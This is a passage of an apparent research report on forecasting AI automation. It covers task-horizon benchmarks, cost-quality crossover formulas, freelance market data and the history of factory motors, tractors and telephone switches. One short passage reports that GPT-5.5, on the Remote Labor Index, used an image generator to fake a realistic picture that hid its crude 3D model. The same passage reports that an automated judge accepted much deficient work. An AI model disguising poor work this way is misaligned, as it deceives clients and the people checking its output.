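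Human grading may flatten the curve too. Suppose the true share of good answers falls from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, and raters accept 75% of good answers but also 45% of bad ones. The share they accept then falls only from 72% to 48%, and the measured logistic slope is less than a quarter of the true one. The MIT raters may be much more reliable than this, but a single worker rated all the answers to each example, so we cannot tell from the data how often two workers would have agreed. Mertens and colleagues tested for errors in the reported task lengths and found that these would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap.

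Records of real work at OpenAI help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

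These figures imply a steep curve and fast improvement, much like METR's, even though the tasks come from everyday work. The table puts the three datasets in the same units. The METR row combines GPT-5's two horizons with the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and the last column assumes each pace continues.

| Data | Fall in log-odds when tasks are ten times as long | Rise in log-odds per year | Time for success to rise from 60% to 80% |
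|---|---|---|---|
| METR: software tasks | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6 months |
| OpenAI: research tasks of 2–4 hours | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 months |
| Mertens and colleagues: written answers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 29 months |

The OpenAI row is rough because it rests on two bands of task length and two dates, and the mix of tasks may have changed, since OpenAI's researchers choose what to give their agents. Still, it is evidence that steep curves are not just a product of artificial benchmarks, because agents doing long technical work seem to improve quickly at any given length of task.

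The MIT data show that success at written work rises gradually on average, but not that it does so for each task. Length alone explains almost none of the variation in the ratings. The survey also used at most two examples of any O*NET task, with five answers to each, which is far too few to trace progress on that task. Thousands of tasks that each improved abruptly at different dates could produce the same smooth average.

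### Benchmark scores as a leading indicator

A benchmark can give warning if models pass it before they can do the corresponding work. At OpenAI, the gap seems to have been about a year. The October figures imply that its agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on real research tasks. GPT-5 had reached that level on METR's test 14 months earlier. The March figures imply a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR had measured a longer one, 1 hour 32 minutes, for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, at least 11 months earlier. This evidence comes from only one company, and the two kinds of task are not strictly comparable.

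Some delay is to be expected, because METR's tasks come with clearer instructions than most jobs and need no knowledge of a particular company or its code. METR has also found that agents score much lower when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark results and real work is very large and growing. He estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, while OpenAI's figures for its own work imply about 12 minutes. But he derived the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, so it is not a METR measurement. Some of the tasks that researchers give their agents may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate however good the agents were. Naam's criticism is strongest against the view that a one-week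 horizon means AI can take over a week of somebody's job. It is weaker against using the benchmark as an early sign, since a longer delay between success on the test and success at the work gives more warning.

Benchmarks are less useful near the top of their range. METR's intervals became very wide in early 2026, when horizons were rising especially fast, and METR did not publish a test with longer tasks until November. A safety team that relies on a benchmark needs harder tasks ready before models master the current ones.

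### Projections since the survey

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will do most of the tasks in their survey acceptably 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because limits on computing power and slower algorithmic progress could hold AI back. The survey includes no model released after August 2025, so it cannot confirm the projection. Their fitted trend implies that a leading model released in November 2026 should succeed at about 81% of tasks that take an hour and a half.

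Newer evidence casts doubt on the label "upper bound". METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If progress on the written tasks had sped up equally, the success rate would now be about 86%, and the level projected for 2030 would arrive around the start of 2028.

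That condition may well not hold, because the estimate covers a single company's models and its cause is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Gains in coding also may not carry over to tasks such as writing social workers' reports. New ratings of 2026 models on the same MIT tasks would settle the question better than any benchmark.

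### How gradual ability can lead to sudden adoption

"Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt," Mertens told MIT Sloan in Murray's *How will AI automation hit*. If firms need 80% success and a safety team raises the alarm at 60%, the team would have almost two and a half years' warning on the MIT trend and about six months at the pace of METR's or OpenAI's tasks. Even six months is enough time for some preparations.

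But adoption can be sudden even if ability improves gradually, because similar firms can switch at almost the same time, as they can when costs fall. If the success rates that firms require range from 78% to 82%, AI improving at the slow MIT pace would cross that range in about seven months, and adoption could go from zero to complete in that time. If the requirements range from 60% to 95%, it would take about six years.

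With a flat curve, tasks of different lengths also reach the same standard closer together in time. In the MIT data, typical tasks run from about six minutes to five days, a 1,200-fold range, or about ten doublings. At 2.7 months per doubling, the longest tasks reach any given success rate about 2.3 years after the shortest. On METR's recent trend of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be about three years. In a rising tide, AI therefore improves slowly at any one task, but it can reach a firm's standard across a wide range of work within a few years.

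The years of warning in the MIT projection are useful only to someone who knows roughly what success rate firms require and tracks AI's progress towards it in each task category. An average for a field can hide large differences between its tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users. An alarm triggered when the average for AI research reached 60% could come too late for the monitoring and too early for the coding.

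## When AI work becomes cheaper than human work of acceptable quality

The success rate a firm should require from AI depends on what failures cost, so some firms gain from a system that succeeds a quarter of the time while others lose money on one that succeeds two-thirds of the time. A firm reaches the *cost-quality crossover* when AI work of acceptable quality costs less than human work, including the cost of checking and errors. Neither falling prices nor rising benchmark scores show where the crossover is, though both bring it closer.

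### The cost of a single task

A firm that gives a task to AI pays to run the model and pays someone to check the result. If the result fails the check, a person does the task from scratch. The firm also bears the harm from errors that the checker misses, and it has to recover the cost of setting up the system. On average, AI is cheaper if

S/N + m + v + (1 − p)H + eL < H

H is what a person's work on the task costs, m is the cost of running the model and v is the cost of checking. The fraction of outputs that pass the check is p, and e is the fraction that pass but hide an error, which costs L. S is the set-up cost and N is the number of tasks over which the firm spreads it. Rearranging gives the pass rate that the firm needs:

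p > (S/N + m + v + eL) / H

Suppose a person costs $50 per task, the model $2 and checking $10, ignoring set-up and hidden errors for now. Each AI attempt then costs $12 and saves $50 if the output passes, so AI is cheaper once more than 24% (12/50) of its outputs pass.

Now suppose that 5% of outputs contain an undetected error that costs $500. The expected harm is $25 per task, more than the combined cost of the model and the checking, and the threshold rises to 37/50, or 74%. The table shows how the threshold changes when one input is varied at a time.

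| Change to the example | Pass rate needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 74% |
| Running the model costs 99% less | 70% |
| Checking costs half as much | 64% |
| Half as many outputs hide an error | 49% |
| People's own work hides the same error 2% of the time | 62% |
| Set-up costs $50,000, spread over 10,000 tasks | 84% |

A chart of model prices would show a large improvement in the second row, but the threshold barely moves. Benchmark scores can be just as misleading, because a score of 60% is more than enough if hidden errors are harmless but too low if they cost $500 each. The firm's size also matters, because a firm with only 2,000 tasks to spread the set-up cost over would need a pass rate of 124%, which no AI system could reach.

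Hidden errors also affect the timing. Suppose 60% of outputs pass today, and the pass rate improves at the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured for written work. It would reach the 74% threshold in about 19 months. But if the share of outputs with hidden errors also halves every year, the threshold falls, and the pass rate reaches it in about four months. A forecaster who tracked only the pass rate would predict the crossover more than a year too late.

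Sending failures back to the AI instead of to a person does not change the 24% threshold if every attempt has the same chance of success, but it increases the savings above that threshold. At a 60% pass rate, the average task costs $32 if a person redoes the failures and $20 if the AI retries them until it succeeds.

Firms may also have a financial reason to stop checking AI's work. In the example, catching an error saves $450, which is the $500 of harm minus $50 to redo the task. A $10 check pays for itself only if it catches errors in more than about 2.2% of outputs. Once AI is reliable enough that checks catch fewer errors than that, the firm saves money by skipping them. This is a separate event for safety teams to watch for, because human oversight of a task category could disappear some time after AI has taken over the work.

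### Vision tasks at 2024 costs

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made the first full estimate of this kind. They asked which visual tasks, such as inspecting products for defects, US firms would gain from automating with computer vision. They identified 414 visual tasks outside farming and surveyed people familiar with the work about the accuracy it requires. They then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost to build, maintain and run for five years, and compared that cost with the wages the system would replace.

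At the costs of the time, automation was cheaper than human labor for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Set-up costs made most of the rest too expensive to automate. In one of the paper's examples, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The paper uses "minimum viable scale" for the amount of work at which automation and human labor cost the same. In the $50 example, with hidden errors and a 90% pass rate, AI saves $8 per task before set-up, so a $50,000 system must complete 6,250 tasks to break even.

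High accuracy was expensive as well. By the paper's equation, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much training data.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, adds that even a firm with 5,000 employees could have automated less than a tenth of its vision work. It predicts gradual adoption because the value of automation varies widely across tasks. Some would not justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing $100 million. Costs therefore have to fall exponentially to produce a linear rise in the share of work worth automating.

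### Why partial automation is often cheapest

Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems accurate enough to replace a person at the task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) dropped that restriction. In their model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to pay for, and people do the remaining work.

The researchers ran experiments to measure how accuracy improves with more data, longer training and larger models. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to work out how much labour each level of accuracy saves. People take longer to decide when more possibilities remain open, so a system that narrows them saves time even if a person makes the final decision. The researchers combined these relationships with a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work and with GPT-4o's breakdowns of each task.

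Partial automation is often the most economical choice because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last and saves less labour. Suppose a task costs a firm $400,000 in labour over a system's lifetime, and that the system saves half of this at 90% accuracy, three-quarters at 95% and seven-eighths at 97.5%. If the data for 90% accuracy cost $100, and each halving of the error rate takes 320 times as much data, then the data cost about $32,000 for 95% accuracy and about $10 million for 97.5%. The firm should pay for 95% accuracy, which saves another $100,000 of labour, but not for 97.5%, which would save only $50,000 more.

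Li and colleagues found that, for firms building their own systems, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for vision-related work, and that most of the savings came from partial automation. The earlier 23% estimate includes all the pay for any task worth automating, whereas the 11% figure seems to include only the pay for the part of the work that AI would take over, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation had become less attractive.

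Partial automation could also keep a task category from flipping to AI. If the cheapest arrangement has AI doing 40% of the work, the AI share will level off there until costs change again. Li and colleagues argue that such arrangements will often last, but they calibrated their model only for computer vision. They expect the same of language models, whose performance also improves ever more slowly with added resources.

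### How a shared service moves many firms at once

Li and colleagues found that the share of work worth automating rises steeply if firms across the whole economy use the same AI service, and that they typically automate most of the task when they do. The Brookings summary estimates that industry-wide services at competitive prices would have made AI cheaper than workers for as much as 88% of the pay for vision tasks, nearly four times the share for firms acting alone.

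The change can be abrupt because many buyers can share the cost of developing a system. If a system for inspecting ingredients costs $1 million to build, no small bakery will build one. A supplier that builds it once and sells it to a thousand bakeries needs to recover only $1,000 from each, plus running costs. On the day the product goes on sale, AI inspection could become cheaper than human inspection for all of them, even though the AI is no more accurate than before and no cheaper to build. Sharing the development cost also makes the size of each bakery matter much less, so their thresholds are closer together.

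Language models already work partly like this, because a developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers. For those task categories, the launch of a product designed for a particular industry may be a better sign of a crossover than the release of a new model. But the supplier also has to pass the savings on. A supplier with no serious rival could charge just under the cost of human labour, which would give customers little reason to switch.

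### What falling model prices do

AI developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. In June 2020, OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By early 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash offered comparable or better quality for $0.10, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). At that level of quality, the price halved about every seven months.

For a lot of work, though, the price of running the model was never the obstacle. A thousand-word article is about 1,300 tokens, so GPT-3 could write one for about eight cents at $60 per million tokens. The 600-fold price cut since then has saved a client less than eight cents per article. The main expense of using GPT-3 was the time someone had to spend correcting what it wrote.

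A falling price per token also doesn't always make a task cheaper. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. The price per token would have had to fall by 65% in those seven months to keep the cost of a request the same. The agents may have done more work per request, so this doesn't show that finished work became more expensive. Buyers also can't know the cost of a request in advance, because the model determines the length of its answer. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that politeness affects the cost, because polite requests get shorter answers.

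Measured costs for complete tasks are more useful. In September 2026, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts for $75 in total, or $1.29 per success. At $60 an hour, a programmer costs that much in under a minute and a half, so almost any human check would cost more than the model did.

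Model prices matter more where wages are low. Suppose the person and the checker in the first example earned a fifth as much. The person would cost $10 and the check $2, but the model would still cost $2, so the threshold would be 40% instead of 24%. If the model were free, the threshold would be 20% at either wage level. As models get cheaper, poorer countries could therefore reach the crossover some time after richer ones.

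*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) offers some support for this. It used a language model to judge whether automating each of 18,797 tasks was feasible in each of 124 countries, given local conditions. In low-income countries, 43% of the tasks were feasible to automate under the US classification but not the local one, compared with 7% in high-income countries. Adding the local scores improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 comparisons using European data. The study compares different countries, so it doesn't show how soon AI use follows when conditions change.

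### Comparisons with professional work

Two benchmarks compare AI directly with paid professionals, and they give very different impressions. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, a result that *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines. GPT-4o, from 2024, managed only 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*.

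Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals an average of 29 hours and often required several kinds of file. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. GPT-5.2 met this standard 2.5% of the time. Agents in early tests often produced amateurish work, left parts out or delivered files that would not open.

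GPT-5.2's 70.9% falls just below the 74% threshold in the worked example and far above the 24% one, so we can't tell whether it had reached the crossover without knowing the cost of errors. A win rate also differs from a pass rate, because work that loses narrowly to a professional's may still be acceptable, and work that wins may contain a costly mistake. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

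The newest GDPval scores are less helpful for this purpose because they are Elo ratings, which rank models against one another and don't measure how often a client would accept their work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, so the leading models are almost equal.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the best current score is probably higher.

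A 15.8% success rate can be worth paying for because the average project was worth $633. If success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects, an attempt by Fable 5 saves $100 on average, before the cost of running the model and checking its work. An attempt is therefore worthwhile if running and checking together cost less than $100. The evaluators capped Fable 5's budget at $150 per project, a limit they chose so that few projects would reach it, so the true cost may be close to break-even. For the median project, worth $200, running and checking would have to cost less than $32.

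Longer projects didn't have lower success rates, unlike longer tasks in METR's tests. This makes it more plausible that large projects could reach the crossover first, although they take longer to check and their errors may cost more.

The index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as saving nothing, but a client who pays for a failed attempt loses money.

Checking the quality of the AI's work is the weak point in any such calculation. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge accepted was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model it was supposed to show would notice that the model was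 crude and untextured.

A client who relied on this judge would spend less on checking but would accept some bad projects without noticing their errors. If each of those projects cost another $633 to fix, the expected loss would be about $74 per attempt, enough to hire a freelancer for more than three hours at the index's average rate of about $22 an hour.

### How usage responds to price

If model prices were a large part of the total cost, usage should rise noticeably when prices fall. For its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic examined a million records of businesses using Claude through its API, which charges by the token. Usage was higher for more expensive tasks. For example, tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up the largest share of usage. After adjusting for the type of task, Anthropic found that a 1% higher cost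 was associated with 0.29% less use.

By this estimate, halving the price of a task would increase its use by only about 22%. The analysis, which Anthropic called preliminary, compares different tasks in a single month instead of following one task as its price changes. It also leaves out tasks nobody used Claude for, where a crossover would have the largest effect.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, also found that demand responds little to price overall, though hobbyists and some developers readily switch to cheaper models. A few very cheap models attracted so much extra use that total consumption rose. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* could not determine whether higher prices increase or decrease the number of tokens per request.

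The crossover formula may explain why usage responds weakly to the model's price. In the example with hidden errors and an 80% pass rate, the AI route costs $47 per task, and the model makes up $2 of that. A 10% cut in the model's price therefore lowers the total cost by only 0.4%. If usage then rises by 3%, that is quite a strong response to the change in total cost. Firms that respond little to the model's price might therefore still respond to cheaper checking or fewer errors.

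Customers also seem willing to pay for quality when the work is valuable. Anthropic found that users choose its most capable class of models more often for higher-paid tasks, and that this pattern is about twice as strong among API customers. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that conversations about higher-paid work also use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. Conversations about the best-paid third of work also took 1.5 times as many turns as those about the worst-paid third. Both the running cost and the human time therefore tend to rise with the value of the work, so a high wage alone doesn't make AI cheaper than human work for a category of tasks.

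### Whether crossovers come before adoption

Nobody has published both the full costs and the AI share for the same task category over time, so the usual delay between crossover and adoption is unknown. The available evidence is indirect. Around the time when vision work accounting for 23% of vision pay was worth automating, fewer than 6% of US firms used AI, though those firms had 18% of employment, according to a finding cited in the Brookings summary. This could indicate slow adoption, but it is also roughly what we would expect from the scale argument, since only large firms could recoup the investment.

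Freelance work should show the effects sooner, because a client who can do a job with AI doesn't post it. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. Clients may have become less willing to pay extra for skill once AI could do passable work.

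More recent figures show larger declines. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on freelance platforms, cites the data firm Vollna's count of Upwork postings for 2025, in which writing jobs fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20%. In early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Not all of the decline is due to AI, because the whole market also shrank. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29% and the total number of projects by 19%.

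Small contracts suffered first, possibly because small jobs are often simple, so AI is more likely to succeed and its mistakes are less likely to be expensive. The client also avoids finding and briefing a freelancer, which can be a large part of the cost of a $50 job. These advantages may make AI worthwhile even though a small contract leaves less of a saving to cover the cost of running and checking it.

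These figures suggest that a delay of two years or more is possible in writing, where AI cost very little to run from the start and ChatGPT was already popular in early 2023. They don't show when AI's writing became good enough, and fewer postings don't necessarily mean a higher AI share. In coding, people adopted AI before it matched human quality, which is consistent with a crossover at a 24% success rate. A crossover is therefore better evidence that adoption can happen than of when it will, and a forecaster who waits for AI to match professionals could miss the crossover.

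### What outsiders can measure

Wages, freelance rates and the list prices of models are public. The number of tokens per task is harder to find, but tests such as the one on Ruby on Rails can supply it. Success rates are available for some kinds of work, including Anthropic's (2026) estimates for tasks that people give to Claude. But those estimates rely on Claude to judge the conversations. The automated judge failed on freelance projects, which is a reason to check such ratings against human ones.

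Firms rarely publish how long they spend checking AI work or how much they spend on set-up. Outsiders could ask what fraction of outputs staff review and how long each review takes. A fall in either would lower the threshold, though it could also mean checkers have become careless.

Hidden errors are the hardest to observe, because a firm can't report an error it hasn't noticed. Finding them requires an expert to thoroughly examine a random sample of work that has already passed the check. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 examinations before the fall and 900 after it. That is expensive, but in the worked example the same fall lowers the required pass rate from 74% to 49%, even if the model's price and pass rate stay the same.

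## The tools and reorganisation that adoption waits for

A technology that is good enough and cheap enough to use can still spread slowly because its users first need other things, such as tools, skills, rules and new ways of organising work. Economists call these *complements*. They matter most for *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which have uses across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. If adoption takes off soon after the last important complement arrives, safety teams could watch for that arrival. The histories of factory motors, tractors and telephone switches show how well this would have worked.

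### Electric motors in factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this system in three stages. Factory owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft (group drive). Finally, they gave each machine its own motor and took the shafts down (unit drive).

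Owners could now place machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where shafts had hung, and extend a building without stopping production. These changes mattered much more than cheaper power, since energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers.

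Even so, the change took decades. Devine puts electricity's share of the capacity for driving machinery at under 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity took longer to respond. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that for about three decades, US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew over 5% a year faster.

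Paul David had earlier used the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why computers were taking so long to raise productivity. He and Wright argue that the electrification of factories depended on cheap power and new buildings. Regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–1917. Owners had little reason to scrap serviceable plants designed around drive shafts until the favourable investment climate of the 1920s let them build single-storey ones. Devine adds that machine tools had to change too. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

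Engineers at the time could see which changes were needed, but not when they would come. At a meeting in 1904, F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools", and G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. An alarm based on the 1904 discussions would have identified the right change, but more than ten years too early.

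The arrival of cheap utility power was easier to follow, because the census recorded it. In the figures Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, purchased electricity drove 28% of factories' motor capacity in 1904, 36% in 1909, about 44% in 1914 and 57% in 1919.

Yet motors did not spread faster as this complement arrived. The odds of a unit of capacity being electric doubled about every 3.7 years between 1899 and 1909, but only about every six years over the next two decades. The benefit that factories got from their motors grew faster after the war. Someone tracking only the number of motors would have missed this change, the most important one, because it came after motors already supplied half the power. Firms could likewise put AI into existing procedures first and only later redesign the work around it.

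### Tractors on farms

The tractor is a clearer example of how one missing feature can keep a technology out of a whole category of work. Ford's Fordson, the first commercially successful model, went on sale in 1917. It could pull ploughs and grain harvesters, but it sat too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton without damaging them. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that such tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops.

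For a corn farmer, doing 38% of the operations by tractor saved almost nothing. The remaining operations needed four to six horses, and five or six horses could work the whole farm, so the farmer would have had to pay for the tractor and still keep nearly all the horses. In 1922, only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

In 1925 International Harvester began commercial production of the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels and could work with both wheat and corn. Gross compared tractor ownership in over 900 Midwestern counties before and after it spread. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 points of growth in tractor ownership, while corn made no difference. From 1930 to 1940 the pattern reversed. In Iowa, in the Corn Belt, the share of farms with a tractor rose from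 29.4% to 55.3% over that decade. In the 1940 census, farms in wheat counties mostly had older tractors, and farms in corn counties had newer ones.

A shortage of credit is a poor alternative explanation for the slow spread of tractors, because about 80% of Midwestern farms owned a car before 1930 but only 25% owned a tractor. Wages are a better explanation. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) reproduces the national spread of tractors with a model in which farmers choose the cheapest way to work as tractors improve and wages change. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractor numbers grew fastest.

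But wages cannot explain why wheat counties adopted tractors first, or why corn counties caught up in a decade that began with a collapse in wages. The new design probably determined where tractors could spread, and wages helped determine how fast they spread once they suited most farms. A forecaster therefore needs to watch both wages and the state of the tools.

People already knew that the missing complement was an all-purpose tractor, which one writer in 1922 called the "logical solution". But an International Harvester engineer recalled that at the end of the 1910s nobody had much idea how to start building one. In 1921 the company's executives voted to stop funding the project, and only special money from the president saved it. Nobody outside the firm could have predicted when the breakthrough would come. But once the company's all-purpose tractor, the Farmall, was on sale, an observer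 had at least five years before most of the growth in tractor use in the Corn Belt.

Sales figures would have helped too, because they change faster than the stock of machines in use. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that general-purpose models rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940, while farmers were still using many old tractors and millions of horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that farmers choosing between horses and tractors were deciding when to replace existing capital, and that the shift to tractors looks much faster when viewed that way. For AI, the equivalent would be the share of *new* projects, contracts or hires planned on the assumption that AI will do the work.

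### Telephone switches

Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and AT&T, which ran most of the US network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

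Part of the delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907, and needed another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. But operators also helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, so the company had to find other ways to do this work. Telephone numbers were also a problem, because in large cities they consisted of an exchange name and four digits, and a dial had only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

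Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections between tasks can block automation. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with a shared task, in this case switching. Automating either of the two lowers the activity's cost by a/2, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by b:

cost = 1 − (a/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − b (if the methods match)

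Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.2, and the cost with both tasks manual is 0.8. If the firm automates only switching, it saves 0.15 but loses the 0.2 benefit of matching methods, so the cost rises to 0.85. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.5. Whenever b is larger than a/2, automating switching alone raises the firm's cost, even if the machine is free. The firm therefore automates neither task for years, then automates both at once.

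That is close to what happened in individual cities. Most places that changed to dial service before 1940 were small enough to convert everyone at once, and the number of operators there fell by nearly half. Nationally the change was slow, partly because small exchanges had less to gain. Manual switching was hardest in large cities, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers and passes a billion at 45,000 subscribers.

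An outsider who warned of adoption when the automatic switch first worked would have been 30 years too early for AT&T. The company's internal documents were a much better guide. In 1917 it advised its subsidiaries to adopt automatic switching for local calls in large cities, and its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. Locally, the signs were public. Exchanges took on temporary staff in the months before a conversion, and newspapers announced the date because people had to know when to start dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross reconstructed most of their conversion dates from those announcements.

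AT&T is a single, unusual case. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation, if anything, encouraged the company to invest in equipment, since it could use the investment to justify higher rates. But no rival could take its customers by automating first. Firms in a competitive industry might not be able to wait so long.

### How long adoption has usually taken

The odds of adoption grew at a similar pace in all three cases once the share had reached about a quarter to a third.

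| Technology | Share at start | Share ten years later | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 25% (1909) | 53% (1919) | 5.7 years |
| Tractors on Iowa farms | 29% (1930) | 55% (1940) | 6.4 years |
| Dial service in AT&T's system | 32% (1930) | 60% (1940) | 6.0 years |

At six years per doubling, a rise from 10% to 50% takes about 19 years. The close agreement is partly luck, because motors had spread faster in the previous decade. But larger collections of cases also show slow change. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. On a logistic curve, the rise from 10% to 50% takes half that time, or 7.5 to 15 years.

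Hybrid corn was an exception, rising from 10% to 90% adoption in an estimated 4 to 12 years, depending on the place. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that it required no dramatic changes in how farmers worked. They borrow a distinction from Agrawal and colleagues (2022) between "point solutions", which fit into an existing process, and "system solutions", which require a new one. Using AI to detect fraud in card payments, for example, is a point solution. Forecasters can use this distinction as a first way to sort task categories, though even hybrid corn took at least two years to go from 10% to 50%.

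People often cite international data as evidence that diffusion is speeding up. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, separates the date when a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in arrival dates but falling further behind in intensity of use.

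The 47 years are how long a technology took to reach a country, and a flip begins only after that. The later study assumes that a technology's adoption curve has the same basic shape everywhere, shifted sideways for a late arrival and up or down for intensity. So the shorter lags show that adoption starts earlier, but not that it goes from 10% to 50% any faster.

There is better evidence that latecomers can move quickly. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, well after the main American utilities had expanded. By the end of the 1930s, its factories were about as electrified as those in the United States. David and Wright's explanation is that a follower can copy a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. AT&T likewise used a procedure from its earlier conversions in its later ones. If AI follows this pattern, the first industries to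 reorganise around it will take longer than the rest, and a safety team that estimates lead times from those pioneers will expect too much warning elsewhere.

### Measuring the maturity of AI tools

*Tooling maturity* is the extent to which a firm can buy or download what it needs to use AI for a task category, rather than build it. Five complements seem worth tracking because their absence can stop a firm from using a model that is already good enough.

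| Complement | What to measure in a task category |
|---|---|
| Connectors to other software | Share of the programs used in the work that AI can both read from and make changes in |
| Agent software kits | Days a typical firm needs to build a first working agent |
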